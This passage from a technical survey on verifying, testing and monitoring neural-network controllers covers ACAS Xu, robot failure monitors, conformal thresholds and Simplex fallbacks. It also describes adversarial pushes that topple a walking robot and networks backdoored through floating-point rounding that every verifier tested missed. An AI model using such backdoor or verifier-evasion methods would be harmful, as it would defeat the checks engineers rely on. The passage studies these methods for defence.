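To halve the error with eight variables, the worst-case theory would require 256 times as many samples, so the arms are much easier than the hardest problems. In October, with a slightly different set-up, the slopes for eight variables were −0.22 and −0.23, which correspond to 25 and 19 times as many samples. In these experiments, choosing starts by adversarial sampling helped less as the state grew. At 3,000 samples, it reduced the error by 59% with four variables but only 13% with eight.

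### What 300 million random encounters missed

Researchers have applied both kinds of analysis to ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied an early design in which 45 small networks advise an aircraft when to turn. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision, computing which states could have led to it one second earlier, and repeated this until they ran out of earlier states or reached a valid starting position. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the state before passing it to the networks. They found failures and replayed them on the original system, without rounding.

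For comparison, they simulated 150 million random encounters between aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million in which the vertical gap was closing.

| Encounter | Random runs that failed | Highest own speed in those failures | Highest own speed in a failure found by analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 1 in 88,000 | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Vertical gap closing | 1 in 21 million | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

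An engineer with only the random results might reasonably have concluded that the system fails when the aircraft is slow and works above about 450 ft/s. The failures at 882 and 964 ft/s are far above that speed, within a permitted range of 100 to 1,200 ft/s. They are also rare, and the random runs measured how rare failures are overall, which the backward analysis can't do.

The analysis proved that the system with rounded inputs has no near-collisions when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, which no number of simulations could prove. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. But it covers less than a fifth of the permitted speed range, and it assumes perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

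### When operation seeks out the gap

Liu and colleagues measured how much the choice of test distribution matters by sampling starts from the same disc in three ways. After a million samples, one method of estimating the reachable set had an error of 0.007 when the starts were sampled uniformly. The error was 0.06 when the sampling density fell to zero at the edge as the square of the distance from it, and 0.18 when the density fell as the fourth power. All three distributions cover the whole disc, so all three would have passed a check that "every start is possible".

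Even without an adversary, operation may also move towards the untested part if the reward is higher there. Suppose a planner chooses the starts in the running example and gets more reward the further out it begins. If its permitted range ends at 0.81, it always chooses 0.81 and fails every time, even though only 1.2% of the range is unsafe. The optimiser in the banana-shaped data set went wrong in the same way when it picked a point where there were no data.

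A network trained to make a policy fail can find subtle gaps that standard tests miss. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned walking policy for a four-legged robot in simulation. Four standard tests applied pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, for example at random or at full strength in random directions. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A second network, trained to choose pushes based on the robot's current state within the same force limits, made the robot fall every time.

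By the zero-failure formula, 1,000 trials without a fall put the probability of a fall below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound can be correct for random pushes without covering pushes chosen to topple the robot. Such pushes can be hard to find. When 100 volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, only three succeeded.

Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on a stronger policy, which a team had used in an underground DARPA competition. This time the adversary could only change the speed commands and falsify the robot's measured tilt by up to 3°. The attack destabilised the policy in simulation and on the real robot. When the tilt error was limited to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both. The robot's own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° during ordinary indoor walking, so the size of the error was realistic,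 though the same sequence of errors would rarely occur by chance.

A proof that allows for disturbances up to a stated size covers every sequence of them, including those an adversary would choose. An attacker can therefore succeed only by exceeding that size or breaking one of the proof's other assumptions.

### Longer operation and changed networks

A plant that starts in a forward invariant set stays there for as long as it operates, but test runs cover only a limited time. Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, train policies small enough for a microcontroller and check them by random simulation. Their guarantee applies to runs of a fixed length that start at a uniformly random point in an ellipsoid. The state at the end of such a run depends on the policy and no longer follows the uniform distribution, so engineers can't simply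 apply the guarantee again to the next stretch of time.

Small failure probabilities also add up. If runs are independent and each fails with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is 63%. Sampling the single-step condition for invariance has the same problem. If each step independently has a 0.01% chance of leaving the region, and the controller acts 100 times a second, the system has a 45% chance of leaving within a minute.

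Any change to the network also invalidates the test results. Engineers often shrink a trained network to fit a small chip, by removing connections or storing its weights less precisely. Cao and colleagues warn that this voids a statistical guarantee for the original network, so they search for small networks directly. Their policies are 0.5 to 7.5 kilobytes in size.

A proof about one network doesn't automatically apply to another either, but parts of it may still hold. Unlike a count of clean runs, the proof in the running example includes a margin that absorbs small gusts at the edge of the certified region. That margin can also absorb a small change in the policy, so a retrained policy whose actions differ from the old ones by no more than 0.03 still keeps the state inside the region. Engineers would only have to bound the difference between the two networks to show this, but they would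 need a further argument to show that the state still settles at the target.

Some proofs don't depend on the network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives conditions for safe driving on a straight highway and proves them for arbitrary values of the model's parameters. Engineers can verify that a network obeys those conditions or monitor its actions during operation. After retraining, they must verify the network again, but the proof about driving remains valid.

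### The plant and sensors a proof assumes

The same highway study found a significant gap between the model it had proved safe and the simulator supplied for the task, and warns that such a gap can lead to unsafe behaviour. To address this problem, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and designs a controller that allows for it. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, so it has some of the weaknesses of sampled evidence.

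Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested verified networks on real hardware in *Case Study*. They trained networks to steer a small racing car round a right-angled corridor using distance readings from a laser scanner, then used the reachability tool Verisig to try to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. In the mathematical model, every laser ray measures the distance to the first wall it meets. In the real corridor, shiny surfaces deflected some rays, so the scanner reported open space where there was a wall.

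Twelve of the networks used 21 laser rays. The researchers ran each of these ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times in the unmodified corridor. Verisig had completed the proof for seven of the 12.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a completed proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without one | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

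One of the verified networks was safe in nine of ten runs with the reflective surfaces covered and in none of ten with them uncovered. A later study, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), also attributes the accidents to reflected rays. The proof was correct for the sensor model, but the real scanner didn't match that model.

In Ivanov and colleagues' experiments with the surfaces covered, 91% of the verified networks' runs were safe, compared with 90% of the other networks' runs. Failing to complete a proof was therefore little evidence that a network was unsafe, at least in this small sample. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the model is accurate.

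The researchers attempted proofs for 16 combinations of network and number of rays. Seven finished, an eighth finished for all but two of its 100 pieces, one crashed the tool, and the remaining seven ran out of time. For the networks with 21 rays, each piece covered a strip of starting positions at most half a centimetre wide and took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. The largest network that the tool could mostly handle used 41 rays, while the scanner has 1,081. Random testing would need no more runs for 1,081 rays than for 21. Newer proof methods are much faster, as the certificate for a drone with ten state variables illustrates.

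### The arithmetic a proof assumes

Most verifiers model a network as computing with exact real numbers. A chip rounds after each operation, so the deployed network is a slightly different function. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to find inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims for a pretrained network.

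Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, constructed networks that exploit it deliberately. Their simplest trick is a neuron that computes

$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

In exact arithmetic, the neuron outputs 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so the neuron outputs 0. The researchers added such a neuron to a network that recognises handwritten digits and connected it so that one of the two outputs scrambles the network's answers. The network was 98.11% accurate at one precision and 0.11% accurate at the other.

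In tests of eight verifiers in ten configurations, every configuration missed both this backdoor and another that depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. One of the eight was β-CROWN, a core part of the α,β-CROWN verifier that researchers use for Lyapunov proofs.

These are deliberate attacks on image classifiers, and they matter most when engineers receive a network from someone they don't trust. In an ordinary controller, rounding errors are usually tiny, and a certificate that holds with a clear margin would still be valid despite them. The margin disappears near the target, where both sides of the Lyapunov condition approach zero. Szász and colleagues suggest that verifiers could give valid guarantees for deployed networks if the chip always performs the same operations in the same order and the verifier follows that order exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic,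 which allows a bound on the rounding error.

### Testing the real system

A test on the finished machine uses its real sensors, chip and motors, so it needs no model of them. In simulation, engineers can make many more runs but must rely on a model again. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), simulation-based testing is generally more flexible than formal verification and scales better to nonlinear systems, but its conclusions depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent those in operation.

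The small number of real runs remains a weakness. With the surfaces covered, the racing car typically had nine safe runs out of ten, which is compatible with a failure probability of up to 39% at 95% confidence.

A few real runs are much better at exposing a badly wrong assumption. If an error in the sensor model causes 30% of runs to fail, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. A single run would have been enough to reveal the failure of the verified network that crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified corridor.

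## Monitoring the policy's reliability during operation

A policy that passes every test before deployment can still encounter a worn actuator or an unfamiliar obstacle during operation. A runtime monitor computes a score at each step from the policy's inputs, its outputs or the plant's response, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Engineers must choose what the score measures and how high to set the threshold.

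Most recent experiments use robot arms that learned tasks, such as closing a box, from human demonstrations. In these experiments, a robot fails if it doesn't complete its task in time, so failures include harmless ones as well as dangerous ones.

### What a monitor can measure

The simplest score is the distance between the current input and the nearest one in the training data. The kernel affinity from which Christensen and colleagues derive an ODD can serve the same purpose. Camera images need a different measure, because two images of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use random network distillation, which involves two neural networks. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change. The other, $f$, trains to reproduce the outputs of $g$ on inputs from successful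 runs. For an input $o$, the score is

$$s(o) = \lVert f(o) - g(o) \rVert$$

The score is small for familiar inputs, where $f$ has learned to match $g$, and usually larger for unfamiliar ones. It can detect a rope in an unusual position, but not a wrong action in a familiar scene.

A monitor's performance also depends on what it compares. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, track the objects in a scene and compare their paths with those in demonstrations. This can reveal when a robot picks up the wrong object with an ordinary movement, an error that a monitor of the arm's motion alone would miss. Monitors that compare whole images tend to raise false alarms when the lighting or background changes. Rolland and colleagues scored several methods on two datasets, using a correlation measure for which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. After calibration,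 the object-based distance scored 0.68 and 0.64, while the best competing method scored 0.22 and 0.33.

Another approach is to train an ensemble, which consists of $K$ copies of the policy with different random starting weights, and measure how much their actions differ:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \pi_k(x) - \bar\pi(x) \rVert^2$$

where $\bar\pi(x)$ is the average action. Training makes the copies agree where there are plenty of data. Elsewhere their outputs depend more on the random start, so disagreement tends to rise on unfamiliar inputs. But the copies may all have learned the same mistake from the same recordings, and then they agree on a wrong action. An ensemble also takes $K$ times the computation of a single policy. Römer and colleagues cite earlier work in which random network distillation outperformed ensembles.

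Many recent robot policies are generative, which means they draw each action at random from a learned distribution. A monitor can sample many actions from such a policy to measure its uncertainty, but the variance of the samples is misleading. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, half the sampled steering actions might be −1 and half +1, which gives a variance of 1. Actions spread evenly from −1 to 1 have a variance of only 1/3, although they favor no particular steering action. Römer and colleagues instead use entropy, which rises as the samples spread over more ranges of action. If the interval from −1 to 1 is divided into ten equal ranges, the entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$ for the two clear options and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for the even spread.

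A monitor can also compare the plant's response with the prediction of a model $\hat f$:

$$s_t = \lVert x_{t+1} - \hat f(x_t, u_t) \rVert$$

In the running example, the policy outputs −0.8 at 0.75, and the model $2x + u$ predicts that the next state will be 0.70. If wear has reduced each push to 90% of its intended size, the plant moves to 0.78 instead, and the error of 0.08 is evidence of the wear. But the error stays at zero when the policy is at fault and the plant behaves as the model predicts. For example, an unworn plant moves from 0.9 to 1.0, exactly as predicted, and then exceeds the limit.

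Rolland and colleagues also tested a prediction score, which uses a network that forecasts where the objects will move. This score was less accurate than their distance score on average, but more accurate for sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt.

Many robot policies plan several actions at once, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive plans overlap in time, so a monitor can check whether they agree. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents a score of this kind called STAC. At each planning step, the monitor samples a batch of plans and compares it with the previous batch over the actions they have in common. The score is the running total of the differences:

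$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar\pi_i, \tilde\pi_{i+1})$$

Here $\bar\pi_i$ is the distribution of the shared actions in batch $i$, $\tilde\pi_{i+1}$ is their distribution in the next batch, and $D$ is a statistical distance between the two. The total grows quickly if the policy keeps switching between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, but slowly if the policy consistently makes the same mistake, such as steadily moving an object to the wrong place.

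None of these scores measures failure directly. Engineers can instead train a network on successful and failed runs to output a failure score. SAFE, an earlier method, computes such a score from the policy's internal activations. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images. One network scores the current images, and another predicts the result of the policy's proposed action so that the monitor can score that result before the robot moves.

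To check whether this prediction depends on the action, Liu and colleagues replaced the proposed actions with actions from other runs of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665, where 0.5 is chance. This measure is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes without an alarm. A learned score needs failures to train on. It can detect a confidently wrong policy if the policy's failures resemble those in the training data, but it may miss other kinds of failure.

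The table gives all five scores for three cases in the running example. The distance is measured from the expert's recording that starts at 0.9. The ensemble has three copies that limit their output to 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and its row gives the range of their actions. The failure score comes from runs on a new plant.

| Score | −0.7, new plant (safe) | 0.75, worn actuator (fails) | 0.9, new plant (fails) |
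|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the recording | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Prediction error | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Change between successive plans | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned failure score | Low | Low | High |

Only the prediction error reveals the worn actuator, and only the learned score reveals that the policy fails from 0.9. The distance score is highest for the one safe case.

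### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction can set the threshold using successful runs alone. Engineers record $n$ successful calibration episodes, compute one score for each and sort the scores from smallest to largest. If they accept false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of successful episodes, the threshold is the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 episodes and a false-alarm budget of 5%, $k = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If conditions haven't changed, the score of a new successful episode is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

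Like the conformal bounds from test runs, that 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. For the engineers' own set, there is a 5% chance that the actual false-alarm rate is above 9%. A set of fewer than 19 episodes can't support a 5% budget, because $k$ is then larger than $n$ and even the highest recorded score is too low to use as the threshold. Agia calibrated one monitor for a real robot at the 95% level with ten successful runs, which can support a bound of 1/11, or 9%, at best.

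Each score has to cover a whole episode. Suppose engineers choose a threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a successful run of 500 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} = 0.993$$

so 99% of such runs raise an alarm. In practice, scores at neighbouring steps are similar, which lowers this figure by an amount that is hard to predict. Engineers can avoid the problem by giving each episode its highest score, $\max_t s_t$. If the highest score stays below the threshold, so do all the others, and the 5% budget then applies to the whole episode. STAC's running total has the same effect because it never decreases.

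Scores often follow a regular pattern, such as a rise whenever the gripper touches an object. A constant threshold has to be above the highest normal peak, so it can miss smaller anomalies at quieter moments. A conformal band follows the pattern instead:

$$\text{threshold}_t = \mu_t + q\,\sigma_t$$

Engineers estimate the typical score $\mu_t$ and its spread $\sigma_t$ from some of the calibration episodes. They then rank the remaining episodes by their largest value of $(s_t - \mu_t)/\sigma_t$ to set $q$.

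Liu and colleagues compared such a band with thresholds set separately for each moment. With the separate thresholds, the average alarm in failed runs came 15% of the way through instead of 45%, counting missed failures as 100%. But these thresholds caused so many false alarms that balanced accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.618.

If two monitors each have a 15% false-alarm budget and either can raise the alarm, up to 30% of successful runs may have a false alarm. In one ReAP test with this setting, 21 of 75 successful runs (28%) had one. Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm would have reduced the false alarms to six, but also the failures detected from 62 to 41 out of 75.

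Calibrating a monitor on successful runs limits its false alarms but not the number of failures it misses. A monitor that outputs one random number per episode would meet a 5% false-alarm limit but detect only about 5% of failures. Agia reports a less extreme case from a simulated task in which two mobile robot arms close a box. One monitor measured how far the policy's internal encoding of the scene was from its encodings in earlier successful runs. Under familiar conditions, it raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs but detected only 25% of failures.

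The bound on false alarms also stops holding when conditions shift, because a new episode is then no longer equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration episodes. When Agia changed the size of the box, the same monitor raised an alarm in every successful run.

### Erratic failures and confident ones

Sentinel, the complete monitor in Agia's thesis, combines STAC with a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video. This model receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and classifies the run as progressing or failing. It is meant to detect policies that act consistently but are stuck or wrong.

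The box-closing policy succeeded in 91% of runs with the usual box and 41% with boxes of other sizes. The table shows how the monitors performed with those boxes.

| Monitor | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the policy's encoding | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Vision-language model (GPT-4o) | 69% | 5% | 21.0 s |
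| Sentinel | 100% | 10% | 14.3 s |

The distance monitor detected every failure only because it raised an alarm in every run. STAC did well here because the policy mostly failed erratically.

Agia also tested changes that made policies stall or drift steadily off course. STAC detected only 44% of those failures. Adding the vision-language model, GPT-4o, raised detection to 93%, but false alarms rose by 7%. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but can be fast enough for a robot that is stuck.

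On a real robot that pushes a chair into place, Sentinel detected all ten failures after an average of 9.6 seconds and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. By the zero-failure formula, a monitor that detects ten failures out of ten could still miss up to 26% of failures.

Some of STAC's detections may reflect how long failed runs last. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over a short recent window and concluded that the totals detect failures mainly because failed runs are longer. When a robot gets stuck, even ordinary scores keep adding to its total until it passes the threshold. When Römer's group used a recent window for STAC, its balanced accuracy was 0.71 on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Agia had found more than 0.90 on that task with a running total, although the two tests also set their thresholds differently.

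### Detection, false alarms and warning time

Römer and colleagues developed FIPER, a monitor that uses random network distillation to detect unfamiliar scenes and action entropy to measure uncertainty about what to do. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and its action entropy may rise briefly in a run that succeeds. FIPER therefore raises an alarm only when both scores are high over a recent window. The table shows averages over three simulated and two real tasks, with alarm times as a share of the maximum run length.

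| Threshold | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Average time of alarm | Guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% | No |
| Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% | Yes |
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% | Yes |

FIPER's guarantee doesn't cover the threshold with the highest detection rate. The other two thresholds still exceeded their allowed false-alarm rate, which averaged 5.5% across the settings tested. One likely reason is that the test runs include changed conditions, such as blocks of different sizes. Römer and colleagues also trained and calibrated the monitor on the same runs, which the guarantee doesn't strictly allow.

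These alarm times don't show whether the alarm came before or after the failure began. Liu and colleagues estimated when each failure began by having a vision-language model inspect video frames from LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated tasks for robot arms. They monitored two policies, OpenVLA and π0, and averaged the results over false-alarm budgets from 5% to 25%. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the detection counts and balanced accuracies they report.

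| Policy | Monitor | Failures detected | Successes with a false alarm | Average alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | ReAP | 81% | 27% | 8% before the failure began |
| OpenVLA | FIPER | 68% | 7% | 49% after |
| OpenVLA | SAFE | 49% | 12% | 5% after |
| π0 | ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% before |
| π0 | FIPER | 85% | 12% | 18% after |
| π0 | SAFE | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
| π0 | STAC | 94% | 78% | 8% before |

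For OpenVLA, ReAP's average lead is about 43 steps in a failed run of 535 steps, while FIPER's alarm would come about 260 steps too late. But ReAP also raised almost four times as many false alarms as FIPER for that policy. STAC's early alarms for π0 are of little use because it also raised alarms in most successful runs.

The comparison isn't entirely even. ReAP and SAFE train on failures, while FIPER uses only successes. OpenVLA normally outputs a single action, so Liu and colleagues had to generate artificial alternatives to calculate FIPER's entropy. The averages also leave out missed failures, for which the warning time is zero.

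A monitor also has to run fast enough to keep up with the robot. For a policy that took 67 milliseconds to plan, STAC and FIPER increased the total to about 224 milliseconds because they sample many plans. With ReAP's outcome prediction, the total was 81 milliseconds. The network that scores current images runs separately and took 10 milliseconds. On a real two-armed robot, the complete monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates, with 40 test runs per task.

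### Behaviour under shift

Liu and colleagues also trained ReAP on seven of the LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on the other three. Its balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 0.68, compared with 0.77 when trained on all ten, even though the researchers recalibrated the thresholds on the new tasks. Random network distillation, which needs no examples of failure, reached 0.66.

Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, try to prepare a monitor for such changes. They start with SAFE's failure score and add runs under altered conditions to its training and calibration data. They produce these runs by placing irrelevant objects in the scene or rewording the robot's instructions, then running the policy again so that its behaviour can change too. They tested the monitor on 2,406 simulated runs per policy with a wider range of changes, and on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter,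 different lighting and altered starting positions.

They report F1 scores, which combine the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows the results at a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, and its last column shows the score of a monitor that raises an alarm in every run.

| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm in every run |
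|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| π0, real | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings. In both real settings, however, it scored lower than always raising an alarm, which scores well because more than half the test runs failed. For π0 on the real arm, the scores imply that SAFE detected at most about one failure in six and SAFECAST at most about one in three.

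For that policy, adding the altered runs only to the training data gave a higher score of 0.45. Successful runs under altered conditions probably have higher failure scores, so including them in calibration raises the threshold and reduces alarms. Adding many more kinds of change, such as coloured tabletops and instructions in the passive voice, generally gave worse results than the original two. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still fail under changes that the added runs don't represent. They don't report how early the alarms came.

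### How many alarms are real

In most of these tests, between a third and two thirds of the runs failed. A policy in regular use should fail much less often, which reduces the share of alarms that are real. Suppose 2% of runs fail and a monitor detects 90% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 runs, there are 200 failures, of which it detects 180. The other 9,800 runs succeed, and 490 of them have a false alarm. The share of alarms that are real is

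$$\frac{180}{180 + 490} \approx 0.27$$

An operator who checked every alarm would find nothing wrong in almost three out of four cases. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because only 20 of the 9,330 runs without one fail, which lowers the chance of failure from 2% to 0.2%.

When failures are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than detecting the last few failures. Detecting all 200 failures would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 27% to 29%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 42%.

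Across all the box-closing tests, a third of the runs failed. Sentinel detected every failure and had a false-alarm rate of 13%, so by the same arithmetic about 79% of its alarms were real. If the policy failed 2% of the time and Sentinel's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 14% of its alarms would be real. For FIPER with its most sensitive threshold, the share at that failure rate would be 5%.

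### Linking alarms to conditions and assumptions

An operator can't tell from a high score what is wrong, so Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, link the monitor's output to conditions in the ODD. Their example is the object detector in a car that parks itself. They start with a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and trace it back through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause it. From these events they identify conditions that sensors can measure, such as fog and poor lighting, which affect detection, or a wet road, which affects braking. They then divide each condition into numerical bands, such as fog that reduces visibility to less than 60 metres.

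The next step is a Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each variable depends on others. It combines the conditions with evidence about the detector's training data, robustness and testing. During operation, the car enters the conditions it measures, and the network outputs a safety estimate with its uncertainty. If fog lowers the estimate, engineers can see that fog is the cause.

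The limits in such a system also need checking. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine their limits by fitting a decision tree to simulated runs, but two of their published rules conflict. One excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while the other allows speeds above 57 km/h when rain is below a certain level, with the other conditions the same. The dangerous misses in Salvi and colleagues' driving study also showed that listed conditions don't explain every failure.

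Monitors can also check the assumptions behind an offline proof. One certificate for the running example covers starts up to 0.685 as long as the actuator delivers between 90% and 100% of each push. A monitor can calculate the actual strength from a single step:

$$\frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t}{u_t}$$

A move from 0.6 to 0.48 after a push of −0.8 gives 0.9, which is just within the limit. If the result were 0.85, the certificate would no longer apply.

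Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose doing this for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The reachability tool Verisig had proved its neural controller safe under assumptions that include these six:

- $A_1$: the vehicle's state is among the starting states that the proof covers.
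- $A_2$: the vehicle moves as the model predicts.
- $A_3$: the error in its distance to an obstacle is within a limit.
- $A_4$: the errors in its distance and heading to the pipeline are within limits.
- $A_5$: it misses no obstacles.
- $A_6$: it detects no obstacles that aren't there.

Which assumptions matter depends on whether the vehicle currently detects an obstacle. If it does, it hasn't missed one, so $A_5$ is irrelevant. If it doesn't, there is no false detection and no distance to get wrong, so $A_6$ and $A_3$ are irrelevant. With $d$ for "an obstacle is detected", the proof applies when

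$$(\neg d \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_5) \ \vee\ (d \wedge A_1 \wedge A_2 \wedge A_3 \wedge A_4 \wedge A_6)$$

(The formula printed in the paper swaps $A_5$ and $A_6$, which contradicts its own explanation.)

The vehicle can't observe its true distance from an obstacle, so each monitor outputs the probability that its assumption holds. Combining these probabilities is difficult because the assumptions can fail together. Murky water, for instance, can cause both missed obstacles and wrong distances. If four independent assumptions each hold with probability 95%, the chance that all four hold is 81%. When it isn't known whether they are independent, the chance can be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

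The result is a lower bound on the probability of safety if the individual probabilities are accurate and the list of assumptions is complete. The bound may be far below the true probability, because a broken assumption isn't always dangerous. In the running example, the loop still settles from 0.5 after the actuator wears.

Ruchkin and colleagues describe a plan and report no experiments. They do not specify how a vehicle should respond when confidence falls, but they expect that identifying which assumption is responsible would help it choose.

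## Switching to a fallback in time

An alarm protects the plant only if some available controller can still save it when the alarm comes. Suppose a heavier load raises the gain of the running example, the factor by which the plant multiplies its state at each step, from 2 to 2.2:

$$x_{t+1} = 2.2x_t + u_t$$

The policy still pushes with at most 0.8, so the edge of its region falls from 0.8 to 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The recoverable set also shrinks, from 1 to 1/1.2, or 0.83. The engineers don't know about either change. Their Lyapunov certificate, which is based on a gain of 2, still covers every start up to 0.761.

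From 0.70, the model predicts that the next state will be 0.60, but the plant moves to 0.74. A monitor compares the two, finds an error of 0.14 and raises an alarm. The fallback then takes over. Two full pushes move the plant to 0.63 and then 0.38, and a push of −0.84 brings it to 0.

From 0.75, which is inside the certificate, the model predicts 0.70 and the plant moves to 0.85. The error of 0.15 is even clearer than before, but after this one step the alarm comes too late to keep the plant within the limit of 2. Full pushes from 0.85 lead to 0.87, 0.91, 1.01, 1.22, 1.69 and 2.72.

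Under the policy, the distance from 0.67 grows by a factor of 2.2 at every step. If the fallback takes over after $k$ steps, it can therefore save only starts up to

$$|x| \le 0.667 + \frac{0.167}{2.2^k}$$

| Steps before the fallback takes over | Largest start it can save |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.742 |
| 2 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 0.682 |

A monitor that avoids false alarms by waiting for a second large error therefore switches too late for starts between 0.701 and 0.742. Above 0.742, any monitor that relies on prediction error switches too late, because the error appears only after the step that makes the plant unrecoverable.

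### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture checks each action before the plant receives it. It combines an unverified high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, with a simpler fallback proved safe in some region. A decision module chooses between them at every step.

Write $\beta$ for the fallback and $\mathcal{S}_\beta$ for its proved region. This region lies inside the constraint set and is forward invariant under the fallback for every operating condition $w$ in a permitted range $\mathcal{W}$. The policy may act at $x$ only if

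$$f(x, \pi(x), w) \in \mathcal{S}_\beta \quad \text{for all } w \in \mathcal{W}$$

and otherwise the fallback acts. To see why this is enough, suppose the plant is in $\mathcal{S}_\beta$ now. If the policy acts, the rule ensures that the next state is in $\mathcal{S}_\beta$. If the fallback acts, forward invariance ensures the same. A plant that starts in $\mathcal{S}_\beta$ therefore never leaves it, however bad the policy is.

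In the running example, suppose engineers know only that the gain lies between 2 and 2.2. Their fallback outputs $-2x$, limited to ±1, and they prove it safe for $|x| \le 0.83$ at every gain in that range. In the worst case, the policy moves the plant from $x$ to $2.2x - 0.8$, so the decision module lets it act only when $|x| \le 0.741$, which keeps the next state within the fallback's safe range. The module can apply this limit without knowing the true gain. At $x = 0.75$, the fallback acts immediately and brings the plant to within 0.65 of zero.

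The rule works only if the fallback's region is correct. If the engineers had proved that region for a gain of exactly 2, they would have obtained $|x| \le 1$, and the rule would have let the policy act up to 0.9. At 0.75 the decision module would have predicted 0.70 and approved the action. At 0.85 it would have predicted 0.90 and approved the next action too, although the fallback could no longer recover the plant. The fallback and the plant also form a closed loop, and engineers have to establish its region offline for all the conditions it may meet. This is usually easier than for the policy, because they can choose a simple fallback.

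### How far to look ahead

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of a planned path. Their fallback is a conventional path-following rule that steers towards a point ahead. They first used contraction to certify a small region around the path, then used reachability analysis to find further states from which the fallback keeps the robot within the limit and brings it into that region. The analysis took about 100 minutes for each of the 24 fallback settings they tried.

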